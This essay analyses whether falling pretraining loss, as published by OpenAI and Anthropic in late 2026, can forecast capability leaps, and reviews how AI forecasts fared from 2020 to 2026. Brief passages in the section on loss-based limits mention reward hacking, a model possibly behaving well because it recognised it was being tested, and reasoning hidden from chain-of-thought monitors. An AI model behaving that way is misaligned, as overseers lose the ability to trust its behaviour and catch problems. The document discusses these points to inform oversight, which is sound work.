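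Even if an untested ability does depend on the same three numbers, the forecaster still needs the constants b₁, b₂, b₃ and c for that ability, which determine how much each number matters and where the curve starts to rise steeply. The forecaster can estimate them only by testing some models on that ability. Without them, a forecaster might know that next year's model will be much better in general, but not whether it will fall just short of what the ability requires or far exceed it.

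Developers can write more tests, particularly for dangerous abilities they can already imagine. In 2023 OpenAI planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before training its large models, and hoped this would become common practice. Such tests and predictions would give useful warning, but only about the abilities they cover.

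## What the loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic show

Until late 2026, outsiders could not compare the largest models' losses with their abilities. Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5 on 22 November, and Anthropic published its own on 4 December. These two curves are the best available test of whether falling loss can be used to predict a leap, because they cover the models in which a leap would matter most.

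### Levels of loss and the abilities that came with them

Pachocki argues that the many techniques AI companies use mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, the quality of the predictor is the main thing to track. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own source code, which it keeps out of the training data. A German summary, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), lists the abilities that Pachocki connects with each level of loss. The middle column here converts the loss into the typical probability that a model gave to the right token:

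| Loss | Typical probability | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
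| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities, which Pachocki expects but can't name |

Ten percentage points separate the model behind the first ChatGPT from one that solves problems mathematicians had failed to solve. Pachocki recalls that soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. This must have looked much like a leap to the people reading the thread.

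Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss is a fair criticism of the first four rows, because Pachocki matched those loss levels to abilities after seeing both. The models in the table also differ in their later training, so lower loss may not explain all of the improvement in their abilities.

The last row is an odd forecast because it gives a level of loss but no ability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in that window and adds that perhaps nobody is testing for them today. If he is right, people will be able to say roughly when a leap is coming but not what it will be. But almost any impressive result from a model at 0.69 would seem to confirm the forecast, so it would be much more informative if OpenAI also said what would count against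 it.

### A sharp turn in early 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, leaving out an unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Lowering it by 0.066 would take three years at the old rate and five months at the new one. METR estimates that the new rate is roughly four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

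When a model reaches Pachocki's window depends almost entirely on which rate continues. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the individual figures and puts GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, at a loss of 0.761. From there, the loss would reach 0.70 in April 2027 and 0.68 in late May at the new rate, or in 2029 and 2030 at the old rate. OpenAI's unreleased model was already at 0.732 in November.

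However, a straight line fits the years 2022 to 2025 poorly. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in about a year at most, and then almost stopped falling. OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, o3, had a loss of 0.902, hardly better than GPT-4's. The much larger GPT-4.5 reached 0.876, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored about the same. So part of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI's main models back to the level GPT-4.5 had reached a year earlier.

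From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.06 a year. A forecaster who assumed that rate in 2022 would have underestimated GPT-4, overestimated most models in 2024 and 2025, and been about right by late 2026. The slowdown may need as much explanation as the acceleration.

### Why the loss fell faster

*gw's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI first applied those two years of ordinary human research, then trained several larger models in succession with computing power it had not been able to use before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been enough time for this, since outsiders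 usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months.

gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and thinks METR should have included it in its analysis. It fits the timing well. It also implies that the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, so 2027 will provide a test.

Another possibility is that AI systems are speeding up the research that improves them. METR studied this at Anthropic in October, with access to internal data. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that METR estimated the pace of progress there had doubled, with a range from 30% faster to three times as fast, and that AI help was probably the main cause.

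That estimate is hard to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Kahn adds that METR could not publish Anthropic's assessment of the extent to which it had made fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs, which would have been especially useful in explaining a fall in loss.

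If AI help were the main reason for OpenAI's sudden turn, Anthropic's loss should have turned sharply too. These are some of the figures that 机器之心 gives for Anthropic. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Date | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
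| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic uses different test text, so its losses aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, but the shape of its curve is still informative. From Claude 1 to April 2026, when Anthropic had a model with a loss of 0.250, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From then to the unreleased November model, it fell by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. This overstates the change, because an unreleased model appears on the chart earlier than it would if plotted at release. Techkoll reports that METR also finds the turn in Anthropic's curve less clear than the one in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026.

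METR found that AI had probably doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, yet Anthropic's loss curve turns less sharply than OpenAI's. This suggests that something particular to OpenAI caused much of the turn in its curve, and a backlog of delayed work is a good candidate. AI help may have contributed at both companies.

The sudden turn might also be an artefact of measurement. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it, but says OpenAI admits the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new method split the same code into 5% fewer tokens (a made-up figure), each token would carry more of the uncertainty, and an equally good model would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then hide a real improvement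 of about 0.05. This could make progress in the slow years look slower than it was, but a change in 2024 can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

Ord also objects that OpenAI measures loss on code, and developers have been training recent models on more code, so the curve may exaggerate the models' general progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. He measured 19 open reasoning models on code, web text and other material, all of it newer than the models' training data. Models that did well on one kind of text mostly did well on the others. This makes it less likely that the extra code explains all of the apparent progress, although OpenAI may have changed its mix of training text more than the developers of those open models did.

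### How much of this was scaling

Loss can fall without larger training runs. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed on the day the company's loss curve appeared that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would be surprisingly small. It would be less than three times as large as the run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 by the usual estimate. Yet the 2026 Claude models are far more capable than Llama 3.1.

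Anthropic's chief science officer attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. According to 机器之心, he argues that better algorithms have driven so much of the growth in capability that a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than the size of its training run. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations. Computation would perhaps still be its most important resource, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all need it.

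Scaling, in the strict sense of more parameters, text and computation for one model, probably explains less of Anthropic's recent progress than better methods do. Outsiders can't say exactly how much each contributed, because Anthropic hasn't published how much computation it used for each model. They know even less about OpenAI, where larger runs played a bigger role according to gw's account.

The two causes may also be hard to separate. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) raises the possibility that some better algorithms work only at large scale, in which case a company that stopped increasing its computation might run out of improvements. Davidson also notes that METR found no coming bottleneck, which is evidence against this.

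Progress from better algorithms is harder to foresee than progress from scale. A scaling law predicts the loss for a given method. When researchers find a better method, they get a lower loss from the same computation, and the old formula no longer applies. Christiano expected people who tracked spending to see large changes coming. A new data centre is hard to hide, but a company can keep a better training method secret until it releases the model, or longer.

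### Capability gains that leave loss unchanged

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve together with a reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he points out that it doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's own models illustrate this. 机器之心 reports the following losses, measured on OpenAI's code, and scores on Anthropic's version of the index:

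| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Lower loss does not translate into a higher score at a fixed rate. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses differ by only 0.002. OpenAI made that gain in about a year, and it is larger than the score gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by another 27 points, but the loss fell about 70 times as far as it had from GPT-4o to o3.

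GPT-4.5 had a lower loss on code than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so ranking the two by loss would put the less capable model first. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

The accelerations in loss and in capabilities also came at different times. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in METR's own index. Someone watching only the loss would have missed the first acceleration and, at least by these measures, would have been wrong to expect a sevenfold acceleration in abilities in 2026.

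Three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation on 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both indexes let models write at length, so improving the second skill can raise scores quickly even if the underlying model predicts text no better. If OpenAI made most of its progress in the second skill until 2025 and more of it in prediction afterwards, the scores could rise fairly steadily throughout.

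Epoch AI's fourth measure, which comes from a test called WeirdML, fits this. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and progress on it did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such tight constraints.

The explanation for Anthropic may be similar. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing thread, notes that OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first change, because they were too weak in 2024 to have caused it. nostalgebraist asks why the second change should not also be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. That would be a serious alternative to METR's view that AI help caused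 most of Anthropic's speed-up. However, it can't explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining.

*General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues against another assumption behind these comparisons, that a unit means the same thing all along the scale. A gain of ten index points may represent a different amount of ability at 170 than at 130, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. The same is true of loss, so "seven times faster" describes only the loss and doesn't establish how fast intelligence is growing.

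### Loss as a warning sign

Loss is still worth watching because reinforcement learning builds on abilities a model already has. Pachocki says reasoning models started from the abilities of GPT-4, whose loss had fallen to 0.91 well before o1 appeared. A drop in loss can therefore be an early sign of abilities that developers will bring out only a year or two later. Some effects of the recent fall in loss may be still to come, so the steady index scores of 2026 don't show that it achieved little.

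Ivanov tried to separate the two sources of progress by predicting each model's index score from its loss and release date. The 19 open models in his sample were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in loss. The uncertainty range for that share is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models.

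If it does carry over, improvements that don't lower the loss would account for about 11 of the 27 points the score rose by in the roughly 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The other 16 would come from a fall in loss of 0.141. At that rate, a further fall from 0.761 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's window, would add about 8 points. This calculation is very rough, but it suggests a much smaller gain than the one from GPT-4o to o3.

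Pachocki could still be right about the window, since one important ability could appear while the index rises by only 8 points. But the calculation is evidence against the idea that reaching 0.69 must bring a leap in every ability at once.

Nobody knows how low the loss can go, which also makes the curve hard to interpret. KIberblick reports Pachocki's point that close to this floor, a small improvement could correspond to a large advance. For example, a drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the loss that a better model could still remove if the floor were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30. Both floors are hypothetical, and the published curve doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

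### Limits tied to loss

Pachocki wants to use loss to control the pace of development. He proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that every developer would agree not to cross until people were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Each limit would come with a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought. When developers reached the milestone, they could continue to the next limit.

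The Slack thread is the reason for urgency. Pachocki thinks discoveries in how to train models could arrive in a similar rush as early as 2027, with AI making some of them, and he doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He considers capability tests a weak basis for an agreement because models soon get nearly everything right and developers have to replace the tests. Loss has been the same yardstick for years, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning.

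Kaplan agrees that AI should not improve itself without human oversight, but objects to relying on loss alone. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. If Ivanov's estimate holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, and would slow it by less if companies moved their best researchers to unrestricted work.

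Companies could also make their loss look worse than it is. 机器之心 lists several methods from Kaplan's article that can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product, such as changing how the training steps shrink near the end of pretraining, or training partly for a goal other than next-token prediction. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this deception would cost a company almost nothing. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could have any level of capability. Index scores are harder to fake, because a company that makes its model do badly on every test either sells a worse product or has to lie about it.

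Kaplan's other concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models that went through later training at the same time, the larger models misbehaved less. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19 for misbehaviour, and Claude Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Kaplan acknowledges that this is weak evidence. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved well.

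Pachocki's side also has a strong argument. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

How well such a limit would protect against an unforeseen leap depends on how abilities change as loss falls. If a dangerous ability grows gradually, developers who stop at 0.73 to run careful tests will probably find early signs of it. If it appears only below 0.70, they may find nothing at 0.73 and continue to the next limit with too much confidence. Closely spaced limits would help them notice the ability soon after it appeared, but would not help them detect it beforehand.

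Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add index scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have also promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which matters because the public sees new models late. In November, Anthropic was already using its best unreleased model internally, and that model scored 6.9 points above its best released one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies wait some days after training such a model before using it for research on more capable AI, so that evaluators can test it first.

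## What forecasters missed between 2020 and 2026

Evaluators with early access can catch a new ability soon after it appears. Whether anyone could have expected it before then depends on how well people forecast AI, and we can now check several years of forecasts. In each case, it matters whether the ability rose steeply with scale, whether it rose quickly over time, whether it was new in kind, whether scaling or a new method caused it, and who was surprised.

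### Two surprises that nobody had forecast

OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, about 15 months after GPT-2. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters and nearly the same design, so scaling was the main reason it could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. This was in practice a new kind of ability. To sort complaints by topic, a company had previously needed to train a model on a large set of labelled complaints. Now it could put five labelled complaints in GPT-3's prompt instead.

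Hardly anyone wrote down a forecast before GPT-3, so there is little to compare the result with. Christiano said in 2021 that GPT-3 hadn't surprised him much, but a remark made afterwards is weak evidence of what he had expected.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which Google researchers tested systematically in January 2022, was a different sort of surprise because the improvement came from just changing the prompt. It worked well only in large models, but scale wasn't enough, since someone also had to think of the method. A forecaster who had perfectly predicted GPT-3's scores with 2020 prompts would still have underestimated what people could get it to do.

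### From 7% to 50% in a day

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) describes one of the first serious attempts to compare AI forecasts with results. In August 2021 his research group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. They had to predict the best score that any system would reach on four tests by 30 June 2022:

| Test | Forecast | Result |
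|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Scores on MATH and MMLU were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had expected a score just above 50% on MATH in June 2025, so progress was three years ahead of their schedule. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast too optimistic. When his group first released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

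The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic. A contest based on the best score on a single date can therefore exaggerate a forecasting error or hide one.

New methods caused most of the jump. Minerva was Google's existing PaLM model, which had scored about 9%, trained further on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its working, and for its best score it attempted each problem many times and chose the most common answer. The jump happened quickly, but it didn't come from a small increase in scale, and solving more problems from the same test is not a difference in kind.

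Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which partly explains their miss. But Eli Lifland, one of the participants, thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, without that limit, from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Its distribution for 2026 put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile, so the group thought there was only about a one in four chance of a higher score even four years later.

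One reader of Steinhardt's post argued that the forecasters should have been less certain because so few people had tried the test. When the forecasters made their predictions, the only results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, apparently without chain-of-thought prompting. The reader recalled that scores on another test, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Scores on a new test can stay low because nobody has applied the best available methods to it.

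### What forecasters learned from Minerva

The next round of forecasts went better. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the forecast he had published a year earlier, and the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

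Steinhardt had published his reasoning, so he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He attributed about 8 points of the 18-point rise on MATH to better training in writing out solutions, and most of the rest to a larger model trained on more data. He had listed most of these causes but had forgotten that larger models usually get more data. On MMLU the gains came mainly from scaling, as he had expected. So forecasters could predict these scores reasonably well once they knew which methods worked.

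People with a strong general record in forecasting, known as superforecasters, were slower to adjust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the best 2024 score on the MATH benchmark was 55%, which models passed a year early. Steinhardt blames this on their failure to foresee Minerva, though some may have run out of time to update their forecasts.

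By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models did much better than expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. The superforecasters' errors on AI therefore reflected difficulty with that subject more than a general lack of skill.

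Minerva also changed people's minds less than it might have. A reader of Steinhardt's first post noticed that Metaculus's expected date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had hardly changed. Even Yudkowsky, who considered gold by the end of 2025 much more likely than Christiano did, had committed only to a probability of at least 16%.

The 2025 Olympiad result was less surprising to people who had kept updating their forecasts, because Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of a gold medal in 2024. The main cause of the result was reinforcement learning applied to large models. Olympiad problems require full proofs, which take a somewhat different ability from giving the right number on MATH, but people had identified that ability years in advance and disagreed only about when models would gain it.

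### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the best example of a surprise that affected many abilities at once. Epoch AI gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 126 on its Epoch Capabilities Index. Fourteen months later the best model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 132. Seven months after that, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 142. The index rose about three times as fast in those seven months as in the previous fourteen, though the margins of error on the older scores are wide.

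To test whether the pace had really changed, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later part. On three of its four measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher, a one-off jump, and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

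Several accelerating curves predicted the later scores about equally well, so the growth rate is uncertain. Reasoning models arrived within months of two other changes, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation when models are used, and the data can't separate their effects. Three of the four measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration there could have gone undetected.

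When Epoch AI looked only at the best score at each date, it found that growth on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. If the April date is accurate, reasoning models can't fully explain the acceleration, though a few noisy scores could easily shift the estimated date by some months.

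OpenAI's staff were probably much less surprised than outsiders, because the company had been confident in the approach since a project in mid-2023. Outsiders already knew the general idea. In 2022 Steinhardt listed better chain-of-thought reasoning as a likely source of progress on MATH. But he expected it to add several points to one test, and nobody in the contests described here predicted that it would speed up progress on most of the field's tests.

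The new method surprised people when it arrived, but outsiders could soon forecast its effects over the next year. From November 2024 to January 2025, AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, and OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecasts for test scores turned out about right.

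### Expected leaps that came late

In 2025 some people expected too much from larger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5, released that February, was OpenAI's largest attempt until then to improve a model mainly through pretraining. It improved on GPT-4o by about 7 points on Epoch AI's index but scored below o1, which was two months older. Anyone who expected the next leap to come from pretraining had to conclude that it would take at least a larger run than this one.

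GPT-5 was a smaller advance than some had expected. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked back on an argument he had found reasonably convincing, that larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress that year. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August, which means that a model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, up from a previous best of 1 hour and 50 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

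Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, concluded that progress had been faster than before but without very large jumps. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. At that rate, the gap between GPT-5's time horizon and 8 hours would take about eight months to close. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours in February 2026, so a forecaster who had expected that leap from GPT-5 in August 2025 was only six months early.

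*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. It predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in software, by the end of August 2025, but commenters on tdo's thread pointed out that the best score was about 75%. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that AI had sped up software research less than the project had predicted. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario, but its annual revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

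People who answered the AI Digest survey expected the leading AI companies to have about half the revenue they did, and expected the public to care more about AI than it did. Cotra, who took the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts had been somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for revenue. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that test scores improve quickly while practical usefulness lags. A forecaster who looked only at disappointing scores in 2025 would have missed how fast people were starting to pay for the models.

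### The faster pace of 2026

In January 2026 Cotra, by then at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon of any model at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 5 hours. By February METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra withdrew the forecast after about a month, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), and guessed that the longest time horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

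The time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on the results of individual tasks. METR estimated that 19 of its tasks would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. She also suspected that very long projects are often bundles of shorter ones. If so, a model that could reliably do two weeks of work might be able to do a year's worth by dividing it up, and its time horizon would jump even though its skill at each piece had improved only a little.

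*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from 5 hours in November 2025, time horizons growing at that rate would reach 24 hours by about the end of July 2026 and about 50 hours by November. Cotra's first forecast was therefore about five months too slow. Her revised guess of more than 100 hours now looks too high, although models that METR hasn't measured might reach it.

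Some tests went from nearly impossible to nearly solved over the same period. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. On the S-shaped curve that capability indexes use, a model family that made this gain in 14 months at a steady rate would go from 10% to 90% in about nine months. The rise was very fast, but the two scores alone don't show that progress sped up.

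It is difficult to say how unexpected the November proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis was, because neither Steinhardt's contest, which covered test scores and computation, nor the AI Digest survey, which covered tests, risks, revenue and public opinion, produced a forecast about famous open problems. Unlike a test, a conjecture also has no partial scores to show progress before it is proved. Scale was far from the only cause, since Alpöge's guidance and the computer-checked proof language also helped. Of the cases here, this one has the best claim to be new in kind, because helping to prove a conjecture that had defeated mathematicians for well over a century is a different job from answering exam questions.

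Computer security is the case that matters most for safety. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, and that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. That supports the argument that better general training can bring dangerous abilities nobody was aiming for.

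But people had already thought of the danger of AI hacking. More than a year before Mythos, the AI Digest survey asked about the risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework, which include cybersecurity. Programming and finding flaws in programs are closely related, so a forecaster who expected AI to get much better at programming should have expected it to get better at hacking too. Developers could have foreseen the ability without training for it, though they could still have been wrong about when it would become dangerous.

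### When the measurements run out

Forecasts are only useful if somebody can later measure what happened, and measuring it is getting harder. In August 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. But it is hard to pay experts to spend weeks on each of many tasks just to time them, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

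METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but an error in the human times as large as the normal differences between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A model with a measured horizon of 40 hours could then have a true horizon of 17 or 92 hours. The trend could also be biased if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, because their times would make those tasks look too short.

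A tenfold increase in the length of tasks that models can complete doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models that improved at a steady rate would have seemed to leap ahead over that first range. This can't explain the fast growth of 2025 and 2026, because the best models were already well past 30 minutes.

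METR's new tasks also cover work that a computer can't grade. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best test designs improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year, but there are too few tasks of this kind to tell yet whether that is fast.

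Other evidence suggests that models do worse on ordinary work than on tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of the longest tasks that models complete at least 80% of the time. Faisal reports the results as 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Extending METR's trend gives estimates 33 and 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario gives estimates more than 100 times as long.

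Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If a quarter of employees' requests were impossible because of missing files or unclear instructions, even a perfect model could not reach 80%. Still, the gap is so large that forecasters who rely on METR's trend have to explain it.

A forecast can look too fast or too slow depending on the measure. Naam says that *AI 2027* greatly overestimated what AI can do by late 2026. In the same month, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said that progress was several months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's estimate for Anthropic. Both can be right if AI helps a great deal with the parts of research that computers can check and much less with the rest. Scores would clearly show a leap in the work that computers can check, but a leap in judgement might go unmeasured for months.

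### Errors of timing and errors of kind

Nearly all the measurable misses were about timing. Forecasters expected models to reach 50% on MATH three years later than they did. Some expected an 8-hour time horizon six months before it arrived, and Cotra expected a 24-hour horizon five months later than it arrived. This is partly because people can forecast only abilities they have already thought of. When a new kind of ability appears, such as GPT-3's learning from examples, there is usually no forecast to check.

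A leap can be unforeseen even if forecasters were wrong only about its timing. A hospital that plans to fix its computer systems within three years is in serious trouble if attackers become able to break into them this year, even if everybody knew that ability was coming. By this standard, the MATH result is the clearest unforeseen leap in the written record. The score rose more than sevenfold within a year, which careful forecasters had thought very unlikely. The main doubt is whether solving contest problems was important enough to count.

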